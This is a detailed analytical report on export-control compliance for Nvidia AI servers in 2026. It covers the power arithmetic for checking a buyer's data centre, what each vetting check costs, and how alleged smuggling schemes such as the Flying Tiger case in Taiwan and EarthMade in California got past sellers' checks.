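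The form is useful because it gives the seller specific claims to check against sources the customer does not control. BIS suggests looking for inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from a different country or a line of business that does not match the order. It also says that unwillingness to answer may itself be a red flag. A false statement is also easier to prove later if it was made in writing rather than over the phone.

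BIS recommends that customers promise not to supply the servers for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A reseller buying for a Chinese internet company might sign that sincerely, even though the sale would need a licence. The general promise to follow the regulations covers this case, but a customer may not understand what the regulations require. A statement that the servers will not go to China or to a Chinese-owned company would be harder to misunderstand.

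### Whether the data centre can run the servers

The seller can test one of these claims with simple arithmetic. A data centre needs enough electricity for the order, and the amount is

$$P = N \times p \times f$$

where *N* is the number of servers, *p* is the power each one draws and *f* is the facility's overhead factor. The overhead factor is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Most of the difference goes on cooling. An efficient site might have a factor of 1.2, and an older one in a hot climate 1.5 or more.

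Take an order for 130 eight-GPU B300 servers, worth about $71.5 million at the US price of $550,000 each. Nvidia's published figure for its own eight-GPU B300 machine, the DGX B300, is about 14 kilowatts. The servers alone therefore need

$$130 \times 14 = 1{,}820 \text{ kilowatts}$$

or roughly 1.8 megawatts. With an overhead factor of 1.3, the building needs about 2.4 megawatts, which is roughly the average consumption of 2,000 American homes. Network switches and storage would add somewhat more.

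The number of racks depends on how much power each rack can supply:

| Power per rack | B300 servers per rack | Racks for 130 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0 | Not possible |
| 15 kW | 1 | 130 |
| 30 kW | 2 | 65 |
| 45 kW | 3 | 44 |
| 60 kW | 4 | 33 |

A standard rack has room for about four of these servers, so supplying more than 60 kilowatts per rack would not further reduce the number of racks needed. Many ordinary data centres supply less than 10 kilowatts per rack. If a customer says it has rented 20 racks with 10 kilowatts each, the total of 200 kilowatts sounds like enough for 14 servers, but no single rack could run even one at full load.

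A site may fail this test for an innocent reason, such as unfinished construction or a plan to install the servers in stages. The seller can ask for the schedule and hold back the machines the site cannot yet run.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the site could run the servers, not that they will go there. Other equipment may already be using the power, and a dishonest customer could show the same two-megawatt lease to five sellers. The seller should therefore ask how much power will be free on the delivery date.

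BIS's threshold for extra scrutiny is a data centre that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If that means the servers' own power, the number of B300 machines that fit under it is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{14} \approx 714$$

or about 5,700 GPUs. If it means the power of the whole building, an overhead factor of 1.3 reduces the number to 549. The order for 130 servers would take up only 18% or 24% of the limit, depending on the reading.

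An order worth $70 million can therefore fall far below the threshold. BIS chose the threshold with remote rental in mind, because a large site can train AI models for Chinese customers. A site with too little power is a stronger sign of diversion than one with too much, so a data centre's small size should not reassure a seller.

The November 2026 rule sets a much lower limit on rental, 12 million TPP. A B200 counts for about 36,000 TPP, so 42 eight-GPU servers, drawing about 0.6 megawatts, are enough to pass it. A B300 counts for at least as much, so if the customer rented all 130 servers to Chinese companies, it would reach at least three times the limit.

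### Which checks are worth the money

The checks open to a seller vary in price and in how easily a front company can pass them. The costs below are rough estimates for one customer in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia, and the checks run from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Rough cost | What a front company needs to pass | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry search | Under $20 | A genuine registration | Very easy |
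| Lease and power contract, confirmed directly with the landlord | A few hours of staff time | A real lease with enough power, or a dishonest landlord | Hard |
| Ownership search | $50 to $2,000 | Someone to hold the shares on the real owner's behalf | Fairly easy |
| Source of funds | One or two days of staff time | A plausible lender or customer to pass the money through | Fairly hard |
| Site visit | $500 to $5,000 | A borrowed room and a good story | Moderate |
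| Independent auditor | $10,000 to $50,000 | Documents and a site that will deceive a specialist | Hardest |

A registry search shows little more than whether a company exists, when it was founded and who its directors are. A seller can still use it to spot careless front companies, such as a supposed cloud provider registered last month as a furniture importer. Searching the US government's screening list is free and takes a few minutes, so there is no good reason to skip it.

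An ownership search often stalls. If the shareholder is a holding company in a place that keeps shareholders' names private, the seller may have to ask the customer who the remaining owners are. The answer could be false, and someone could be holding the shares for a Chinese buyer under a private agreement. If the customer refuses to answer, that is one of BIS's red flags, and the seller should not ship until it has resolved the red flag.

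Confirmation from the landlord is probably the most useful check for the effort involved. BIS recommends something similar, a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. The seller has to find the landlord's phone number independently, because the customer could give a friend's number instead. The customer will usually need to authorise the landlord to answer. The seller can ask how many kilowatts the customer has contracted for and from what date, and compare the answer with its own calculation. If the customer owns the building, the electricity company may be able to confirm the supply instead.

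A source-of-funds check looks at where the customer got the money. A two-year-old company with $100,000 in capital cannot pay $71.5 million by itself. It may have a bank loan or an advance from a large client, both of which are normal, but it should be able to show the agreement. The seller can then check the lender or client too, which can reveal the real buyer even if the company's registration and address are in order.

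A site visit is good evidence that a site exists, but weaker evidence that the customer controls it or will put the servers there. A dishonest buyer can prepare for a visit it knows about, as prosecutors allege one did in Taiwan. The visitor should bring the lease and the power calculation, and talk to the data centre's own staff without the customer present.

An independent auditor can combine all these checks and has the technical knowledge to spot equipment that could not work. The seller should choose the auditor, even if the customer pays, because the customer could look for one that asks few questions.

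A manufacturer can afford all six checks on large orders, and can delay production until it is satisfied. However, it may never deal with the end user, which makes the checks harder. A distributor can also do all six, and its credit department already collects some of the financial information. But it handles many orders, so it will probably reserve visits and auditors for the large or unusual ones.

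A small reseller can search the registries, call the landlord and ask who is paying. If the data centre is in the same city, a visit costs almost nothing. The reseller usually cannot afford an auditor unless the customer or the distributor covers the fee. It often knows the customer best, but it has the most to lose if the sale falls through, and it may be part of the scheme. The distributor therefore needs to at least call the landlord itself.

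### How vendors tightened their checks in 2026

Nvidia became stricter about its customers as the investigations into diverted servers spread. In July, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked the change to the inquiries at Supermicro. Two weeks later, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and had toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

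Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, describes field inspections and phone calls to check whether customers' businesses were genuine. The Polish site Telepolis.pl adds, in *NVIDIA mówi dość. Gigant zaczyna walkę z przemytem*, that Nvidia's staff reviewed contracts and interviewed end users to rule out shell companies. These checks resemble the stronger ones in the table. However, Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* attributes the whitelist story to the Financial Times, so the articles may all rest on that one newspaper's reporting.

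The size of the cut is hard to interpret, because Nvidia may have removed hundreds of fronts or just small companies that it had no time to investigate. Being on the list also does not prove that a buyer is legitimate. According to the Taiwanese indictment, the buyer in that case had got itself approved.

In November, Nvidia reportedly told its data center customers to limit their own business from Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* puts the limit at 49% of an operator's business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a requirement to earn 51% of revenue outside China.

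That cap would keep an operator just below the share at which BIS regards a Chinese company as the main user of a data centre, but it would not ensure compliance with the rule that followed later in the month. If Chinese customers used 49% of the computing power, they would be using more than 12 million TPP at any site with more than about 85 eight-GPU B200 servers.

Also in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia announced a broader version on 30 November. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia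 will also apply the new remote-access rules to GPU servers worldwide and set up a team for national security and global intelligence.

Nvidia has an advantage over BIS because it can refuse to supply a customer without proving that anyone broke the law. It can also require cloud providers to share information as a condition of partnership, and an honest provider has good reason to want that partnership.

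Less is public about what the server manufacturers changed. Telepolis.pl reports that Nvidia told its partners to improve their export-control procedures, but not what each partner did. Supermicro disciplined employees after its internal investigation, which might make sales staff more careful but doesn't itself add a check.

### Cost, delay and the second buyer

Companies that sell or rent out servers object to stricter checks mainly because of the cost. Pareekh Jain, an analyst quoted by Business Today, expects Indian cloud companies to need compliance, legal and operational staff just to get through Nvidia's vetting. Another, Devroop Dhar of Primus Partners, worries most about start-ups, which have tight budgets and need GPUs quickly.

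Checks cost little relative to a large order. Even $50,000 is only 0.07% of the $71.5 million order, but it is more than Supermicro's gross margin on a single server, which was $35,000 in late 2025. Sellers can solve this by running the cheap checks on every buyer and the expensive ones only on orders above a certain size, as Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary did with its visits for eight servers or more. They then have to add up orders from companies with the same owner or address, or a buyer can stay under the limit by splitting its order.

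Delaying a shipment to run checks can cost more than the checks themselves. At an interest rate of 8% a year, keeping $71.5 million worth of servers in a warehouse costs about $110,000 a week, more than twice as much as a thorough audit. But customers often wait for GPUs anyway, so the cost of delay is small if the seller investigates during that time rather than when the servers are ready to ship.

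Cloud providers have a different complaint about Nvidia's 49% limit. Udinmwen quotes one comment that "It will definitely hurt business." That is very likely true, since the limit affects rental customers whom many providers believed they could lawfully serve, and better paperwork will not bring back the revenue from them.

A reseller may have an honest reason to conceal its customer's name, because the manufacturer could approach that customer directly and cut the reseller out. An independent auditor can confirm the end user's identity without passing on the name. This gets around the strongest objection to checks before shipping, which is that a seller cannot see beyond its first buyer. Katten recommends that contracts prohibit restricted use and resale, and include rights to audit the customer and to suspend or end the service, though these rights only help if the seller uses them.

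The November rule weakens the objection as an excuse, because a seller that gets no answer from a foreign data centre can no longer assume there is no problem. The objection still fairly describes the limits of checks before shipping, since a buyer may pass every check honestly, run the servers for a year and then sell them to someone else. National Law Review therefore advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect a change of use after delivery.

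## How a reseller was approved as an end user in Taiwan

A Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger Technology, passed checks much like these in 2025 and obtained 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators, supposedly for its own use. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung announced charges over the sale. They allege that Flying Tiger was a reseller, that 74 of the servers went to China, and that employees of Supermicro and Nvidia helped the company pass the checks. No court has ruled on the allegations, and at least two of the accused deny them.

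When the prosecutors made the first arrests in May, they said they were not acting on the US case against Supermicro's co-founder, though they had not yet established whether the two cases were connected (UDN's *在台買搭載輝達高階AI晶片伺服器再轉賣中港澳 基檢聲押3嫌*).

### The checks on the buyer

A sale to a local end user in Taiwan needed no US licence, so Nvidia and Supermicro were responsible for vetting buyers. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a detailed account of the prosecutors' press release, describes their requirements. A buyer first needed Nvidia's approval and a place on its whitelist of approved buyers. It then had to declare the end use and the end user, and both companies had to review the declarations before it could buy. The buyer could not resell the servers and, for a large order, also had to accept a site inspection.

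Reports differ on how large an order had to be to require a visit, though an order for 130 servers met either threshold. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) says more than eight servers, while The Business Times says eight or more. Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese wording is 八台以上, literally "eight and above", and Taiwan's Criminal Code includes the stated number in such expressions, so "eight or more" is the better reading.

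In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives described the company's vetting to Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They said Nvidia checked whether customers had enough power for the chips, where they were registered, who was backing them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen recalled that the executives "claimed to have a compliance regime that made smuggling impossible", according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation in The Business Times.

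These are sensible questions. Prosecutors say that a few months later Nvidia got false answers to two of them, about power and financial backing. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, so it presumably relied on sales and partner staff for many of the facts about a buyer.

A list of approved or forbidden buyers also has to be enforced. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on an internal block list in June 2025. Yet Nvidia hardware worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia has not explained why, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

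### How Flying Tiger won approval

Prosecutors say the plan began in February 2025. Flying Tiger's owner and its general manager allegedly took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point, and got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist by "unidentified means". According to Associated Press, some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information, which may have helped with the whitelisting or at a later stage.

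Flying Tiger's line of business should have raised a question, because the company traded servers and now wanted to run 130 of them itself, or 1,040 accelerators if each server held the usual eight. A trader may well decide to go into cloud computing, but it should then be able to name customers who intend to rent the computing power, and Nvidia could have called those customers to check.

In July 2025, the two men allegedly began working with a senior sales manager surnamed Lin at Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary. Lin allegedly told them how the review worked so that they could prepare the right documents in advance, and asked a senior partner manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia for an allocation of servers. Sales staff routinely tell customers which forms to fill in, so the accusation about Lin's advice depends on what he knew about the buyer. His advice would have done less damage if someone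 outside the sales department had also asked Flying Tiger questions that were not on the standard list.

Flying Tiger did not have the money for the order. Albatron Technology, a distributor of Supermicro's servers, placed the order and advanced the payment. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that this avoided a review of Flying Tiger's funds. The purchase would have looked normal on Supermicro's books, because distributors often buy on a customer's behalf and give the customer credit. A credit check on Albatron would show that it could pay Supermicro, but not how Flying Tiger would repay Albatron.

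Prosecutors also say that the money for the goods came from a Chinese company and that Chang concealed this. The two accounts are consistent if the Chinese buyers were repaying Albatron's advance. Supermicro could have discovered the Chinese funding by asking Flying Tiger where its own money came from, regardless of the distributor's credit. Finding a contract with a Chinese client would have ended the sale.

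In September 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager gave Supermicro the declaration. According to UDN, the manager named Flying Tiger as the end user, promised not to export or re-export the servers to parties under US sanctions, and stated that the company was renting space for them at Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator. The promise did not cover every sale that requires a licence, because a sale to a Chinese company can require one even if the company is not on a sanctions list. The claims about the end user and the site were both specific enough to check.

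As evidence for the site, Flying Tiger used a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. A quotation shows that a customer has asked for a price, but doesn't oblige it to rent anything. A reviewer who insisted on a signed contract would have stopped the application, at least until Flying Tiger produced or forged one.

Calling the landlord, usually one of the best checks, might have failed in this case. Prosecutors accuse a project manager at the landlord, Chief Telecom, of helping to make it look as if Flying Tiger had leased enough space, and he could have been the contact that Flying Tiger gave the seller. The seller would have needed to call Chief Telecom's contracts or billing department and ask whether Flying Tiger had signed for the space and paid a deposit.

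### The visit to Chief Telecom

Nvidia and Supermicro sent staff to Chief Telecom on 10 September 2025. The Business Times reports that Chang and one of the two Supermicro defendants visited with "unsuspecting" colleagues from their Taiwan offices. Chang allegedly knew that the lease was only a quotation and that the area could not hold 130 of these servers, but did not tell his colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, adds that the site was short of racks, power and bandwidth.

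A visitor might easily miss this shortage, because someone walking through a large data centre cannot tell which racks a particular customer has rented. It was easier to find from the paperwork. The servers alone would have drawn about 1.8 megawatts, by the calculation in the previous section, and a data centre's quotation normally states how many racks and kilowatts it covers. An engineer could have compared the two power figures in a few minutes without going to Taiwan.

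Chang then told Nvidia executives that the inspection was complete and asked for their approval. According to UDN, the review had not yet finished. If that is right, the executives were told about the visit but not its findings. They could have asked for the number of racks, the contracted power and a copy of the lease, from someone other than the manager requesting the allocation.

Two companies formally vetted the buyer. If the prosecutors are right, both looked at the same documents and the same room, which a few people who wanted the sale to go through had prepared or presented. Neither company had a source of its own, so the second review added little.

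### A second manager finds out

Supermicro approved the sale and delivered the servers in batches of 2, 64 and 64. By then, according to UDN, the first buyer Flying Tiger had found apparently could not pay, and Flying Tiger feared it would lose its place on the whitelist if it did not complete the purchase. Albatron's general manager therefore introduced Chinese buyers. On this account, Flying Tiger was looking for someone to sell to before the Chinese buyers appeared, so its claim to be the end user was already false. The whitelist also gave it a reason to buy servers it could not afford.

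Another senior sales manager at Supermicro, surnamed Wang, allegedly discovered the scheme by accident. A friend who ran a company called Long Wins had a Chinese customer looking for servers and asked Wang about supplies. Wang searched Supermicro's internal system, saw that Albatron had stock, and then learned that Lin was selling servers to China. According to UDN, he used this against Lin to demand a share of the servers for Long Wins, and Lin agreed in order to keep him quiet.

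If a sales manager could come across the problem in the company's own system, a compliance officer could probably have found it by looking. Servers meant for an end user's data centre should not be available from a distributor. Supermicro could have searched regularly for such cases, but the search would have had to be done by someone who did not earn a bonus from the sales.

The dates and numbers in UDN's report give the following shipments:

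| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route | Whose Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly from Taiwan | Flying Tiger's |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | Long Wins's |
| 2 and 24 February | 24 | Through Indonesia | Flying Tiger's |
| After the third delivery | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Long Wins's |
| Stopped before export | 56 | Intended to go through Japan | Flying Tiger's |

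Lianhe Zaobao places the deliveries to Flying Tiger in January and March, so all 66 servers in the first two batches had left Taiwan by 24 February, before Supermicro delivered the third. A second visit to Chief Telecom at the start of March should have shown that none of them were there, and Supermicro could have kept the last 64. A seller that delivers in stages can check that each batch has been installed before it delivers the next. Checking would have cost very little here because the data centre was in Taiwan and both companies had offices there.

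Taiwanese customs stopped the final 56 servers by asking for an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. The man handling the exports allegedly submitted false information to get one, which exposed him. Customs had no stake in the sale, and as far as the charges show, the group had no one to help it in the government office that issues the permits. Luck also played a part, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*, which reports that the coast guard came across the server trade while investigating drug smuggling.

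### The money

Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's owner and general manager made $21,205,531 from the 74 servers after paying for the goods. That is

$$\frac{21{,}205{,}531}{74} \approx \$287{,}000$$

per server. The New York Times values the 74 servers at nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each, which is the price of an eight-GPU machine. Adding the two figures gives a sale price of roughly $830,000. This lies between the Chinese prices that Pan and colleagues reported for late 2025 and April 2026, so the prosecutors' figure is plausible for sales in early 2026. Transport and other people's shares may still have had to come out of it.

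The two Supermicro managers received far less. Prosecutors say they went along with the sales to earn high performance bonuses, which came to about $63,000 and $84,000. Together, the bonuses equal 0.7% of the alleged proceeds. If they were for the whole order, each was roughly 0.1% of the order's value. Wang allegedly took a share of the profits too. Lianhe Zaobao gives no figure for Chang, so his motive is less clear.

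Supermicro paid the bonuses, so it was in effect rewarding its staff for breaking its own rules. It could weaken that incentive by withholding the bonus on a large order until someone outside the sales team has seen the servers running.

### The charges and the answers to them

According to Taipei Times, eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth is accused in a related case of siphoning money from a distributor. Prosecutors used these offences because Taiwan had no criminal export offence that fitted. Headlines give the number charged as eight, as in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), or nine, depending on whether they include the related case. Flying Tiger's owner has fled, and prosecutors are still looking for him.

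| Defendant | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, Nvidia | Hid the lack of space and money, and sought approval | 5 years |
| Lin, Supermicro | Explained the review to the buyer and requested the allocation | 5 years |
| Wang, Supermicro | Found out about the sales and took a share | 5 years |
| Head of Long Wins | Arranged the sale of 34 servers to a Chinese customer | 5 years |
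| General manager of Flying Tiger | Planned the scheme and submitted the false declaration | 3 years |
| Project manager at Chief Telecom | Helped to fake the lease | 3 years |
| The man who handled the exports | Used false export documents | 18 months |
| General manager of Albatron | Placed and financed the order | Leniency, because he admitted the offence |

Prosecutors want a longer sentence for the Nvidia manager than for the man who allegedly planned the scheme with Flying Tiger's owner. They call Chang the "core figure" and say he tried to shift the blame after his arrest.

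Chang told the Keelung District Court in October that the charges misunderstood his job. He argued that the process had set procedures and that many of the decisions were not his alone. That is very likely true, since Nvidia's executives had to approve the order and other staff attended the visit, but it does not address the accusation that he withheld facts these colleagues needed. The accusation has also changed. When the court detained him in July, UDN's *涉嫌助高階AI伺服器非法售往中國 全球AI伺服器霸主輝達張姓經理收押* reported that he had issued a document that misled government officials into allowing the exports. Reports of the August indictment focus on what he told Nvidia.

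Nvidia supports Chang and says that he should not be under investigation. In NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, the company says that it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew of the alleged diversion. That statement does not cover whether he hid the lack of space to get a sale approved, which he could have done without knowing that the servers would go to China. Nvidia's support is still awkward for the prosecution, which argues that Chang harmed the interests of Nvidia and Supermicro.

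Nvidia also disputes that a lack of data-centre space is a warning sign. When it was asked earlier about approved buyers that allegedly lacked the space and then diverted the hardware, it replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America". That argument may excuse a company that admits its building is not ready, but Flying Tiger had declared that it was already renting the space.

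The Chief Telecom manager denied the charge at a second hearing in mid-November. He compared the company's role to a landlord's and said customers in the industry often move their servers. A landlord would not normally need to know where a tenant takes its equipment, but the accusation concerns the months before any servers arrived, when he allegedly helped Flying Tiger pose as a tenant.

Both hearings were preparatory, to settle which points the two sides dispute, and by mid-November the court had not reached a verdict.

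Taiwan has accused neither Nvidia nor Supermicro of wrongdoing. Supermicro wrote in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a 1 July letter to customers, that it had been helping the authorities for several months. In August it attributed the arrests of two former employees to that cooperation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in May that it was up to Supermicro to improve its checks. Supermicro replied that its policies matched those of companies like Nvidia, and called for an industry-wide solution.

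## How resellers and freight forwarders move servers across borders

Taiwanese customs stopped the last of Flying Tiger's servers by asking for an export permit. Until November 2026, a company shipping similar machines from the United States to a locally owned buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand needed no licence, so American customs officers had no such document to ask for. The company still had to file other paperwork, but much of that was the company's own claims about where the servers were going.

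### The papers for one shipment

Suppose in early 2024 a reseller in California sells ten H100 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur. The reseller writes a commercial invoice with the buyer's name and the price, and a packing list of what is in each crate. Because the goods are on the US control list, the invoice must also include a warning not to send them to another country or user without any required US authorisation.

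The reseller then hires a freight forwarder, and one of the two companies files an export declaration, called Electronic Export Information, in a US government system. The main entries are the exporter, the consignee, the goods and their value, the export control number, the country of ultimate destination, and either a licence number or a code showing that none is needed. The exporter must give the destination it knows of at the time. It also puts the consignee in a category, such as "reseller", so it can truthfully declare a shipment to a company that plans to resell the servers.

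Software checks that the entries are complete and consistent, then issues a number that the carrier needs before it can take the goods. Customs officers can hold a shipment and open the crates, but do so for only a small share of exports.

| Document | Who fills it in | What they declare | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The buyer | Who will use the servers, where and for what | The seller, if it makes the effort |
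| Invoice and packing list | The exporter | The buyer, the price and the contents of each crate | Customs officers, for the shipments they inspect |
| Export declaration | The exporter or its forwarder | The consignee, destination, value and licence status | Software, and US officials in selected cases |
| Air waybill | The carrier or forwarder, using the exporter's details | The sender, consignee, airports and weight | The carrier, which weighs and screens the cargo |
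| Import declaration | The importer or its agent | The goods, their value and their origin | Local customs, mainly for tax and banned goods |
| Re-export declaration | Whoever sends the goods on | The new consignee and destination | Customs in the transit country, under local law |

An officer who opens a crate in Los Angeles and finds an H100 server cannot tell whether the company in Kuala Lumpur will keep it.

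If that company re-exports the servers to China, it needs a US licence, but it files its customs declaration with Malaysia. The US export system has no record of this second shipment. Malaysian customs had little reason to object in 2024, because Malaysia didn't require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips until July 2025. Transshipment is also common in Singapore and Malaysia, whose ports and airports handle goods for the whole region.

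The forwarder often knows more about the route than the manufacturer does. It has the delivery address and learns of any late changes, and whoever books the flight from Kuala Lumpur to China knows where the servers are going. US rules forbid forwarders from moving goods when they know that doing so would break the export regulations. But forwarders handle thousands of consignments and rely on what their customers tell them. It is normal for a forwarder to be listed on the paperwork as an intermediate consignee. If it is listed as the ultimate consignee, the seller should ask who the real customer is.

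### Four cases compared

Prosecutors have described four schemes in which servers crossed, or would have crossed, at least one transit country. Their accusations remain unproven.

| Case | Who bought, and from whom | Route | How it came to light | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthMade | A California reseller, from US manufacturers | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Not public | Owner pleaded not guilty, 5 October 2026 |
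| Singapore | Aperia Group from Dell, Supermicro and Asus; Luxuriate Your Life from Supermicro | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Anonymous tip-off | Fifth person charged, 12 November 2026 |
| Florida | A supposed property company, from an Alabama distributor | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Not public, though law enforcement stopped two of four exports | Four people charged, November 2025 |
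| Zheng, Kelly and English | A man claiming to represent Thai companies, from a California hardware company | Thailand to China, as planned | Checks by the seller and the chip designer | Criminal complaints, March 2026 |

Officials have not said publicly that an export declaration exposed any of these schemes. That may be partly because investigators do not like to explain their methods, and partly because these shipments needed no permit.

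### When the buyer is in the same country

A company in Alabama that sells a server to a company in Florida is not exporting it, so it files no export declaration and names no foreign consignee. If the Florida company later sends the server abroad, it becomes the exporter and files the declaration. A dishonest buyer can therefore buy a server domestically and then describe the export however it likes.

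In the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors accuse Brian Raymond, Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and Jing Chen of conspiring to send GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied Nvidia GPUs to Ho, who controlled Janford Realtor in Tampa with Li. The department says Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Janford Realtor claimed an address in a Tampa office building and that the companies receiving the goods in Asia were also fronts.

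Raymond looked like a suitable customer to a manufacturer. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes his company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware names the company as Bitworks and reports that it acquired the hardware legally. An estate agent buying AI accelerators is a clear mismatch between customer and order. Raymond's company was best placed to notice it, but prosecutors say he took part in the scheme.

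The group allegedly got 400 A100 GPUs to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise systems with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department does not say where or how agents found these goods.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants received more than $3.89 million from China. If all of that was for the 400 A100s, the price was about $9,700 each, which is believable for an older GPU. That would leave nothing for the ten H100 systems, which would have cost about $2.8 million at the price EarthMade paid for similar servers. The Chinese buyers may not have paid for the stopped goods yet, or investigators may have traced only part of the money. Agents arrested all four defendants in November 2025, and the prosecutors' claims were still allegations when *Encrypted texts reveal how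 Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) described the case in May.

Under US law, a company may not sell a server to a domestic buyer if it knows the buyer is going to export it illegally. It can also ask an American reseller for an end-user statement. But if the buyer doesn't mention exporting and nothing looks odd, the seller has no export paperwork that would prompt it to ask where the server is going. The November 2026 rule does not change this, because BIS reviews the export, not the domestic sale before it.

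The same gap helps explain why manufacturers' records can mislead investigators. A manufacturer may accurately record a sale as American, with an American invoice and delivery address.

### EarthMade and the 27 servers

The manufacturers that supplied EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, knew that it intended to export the servers. On 1 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say that he and others gave the manufacturers false documents showing users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Freight forwarders then allegedly took the servers, which contained A100s and H100s, from those countries to China.

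EarthMade would have passed some of the simpler checks. Lui founded it in 2021, before the October 2022 controls, according to World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found a working website with a wide range of servers based on Supermicro machines and one Dell model. The Justice Department has not named the manufacturers in the case.

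One order shows how the paperwork looked. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. In January 2024, Lui emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian "transshipment company" wanted 70 servers. He attached a compliance form stating that the company understood it could not send them to restricted destinations. Later that month he ordered 27 from a US manufacturer for about $7,614,000, or

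$$\frac{7{,}614{,}000}{27} = \$282{,}000$$

each. He and a co-conspirator shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, with a packing list identifying them as servers that could not go to China without a licence. In March, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China.

If this account is right, the warnings in the paperwork were accurate but made no difference. The form and the packing list may help prosecutors prove that the people involved knew the rules, but neither required anyone to look for the servers. The manufacturer could have asked for photographs or a visit in March, when the servers were already gone. It is also unclear what the Malaysian official did with the information, or why the co-conspirator was writing to an official. US prosecutors obtained their indictment two and a half years later.

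The order was also small compared with the alleged total. At $282,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or roughly 40 orders of this size. A manufacturer that reviewed each order separately might not have noticed how many servers one modest reseller was sending to Southeast Asia. If several manufacturers supplied EarthMade, each would have known only about its own share.

Two claims about the case need caution. In the Justice Department's release, an FBI official said Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government, but the published details of the 27-server order mention only a buyer based in China. STL.News also quotes a senior official on "staged dummy servers" (non-working replicas meant to fool inspectors). The release, which the department updated the afternoon it came out, includes a statement from the same official that doesn't mention them.

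Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October. World Journal reports that the judge allowed bail of about $1.5 million, secured by three properties, with limits on travel and bank transfers. Lui's lawyer argued that he was not a flight risk, saying Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking at a business partner in New York. The EarthMade investigation may therefore have grown out of an earlier one, though prosecutors haven't said so.

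### Why payment from a shipping company is a warning sign

Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. That is up to 59% of the $300 million in servers, if both figures are close to the minimums prosecutors give.

A shipping company normally bills customers for moving their goods and has no reason to pay the seller for them, but EarthMade paid for the servers. Flying a crated server from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur might cost around $2,000, less than 1% of what EarthMade paid for one. At that rate, $176 million would cover the freight on 88,000 servers.

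A payment like this suggests that someone else is buying the servers. The seller does not learn which bank the real buyer uses or which country the money comes from, either of which might reveal a Chinese customer. Albatron's advance had much the same effect in Taiwan. In March 2023, three US government departments advised companies to watch for payments from a country or business not listed on the end-user statement.

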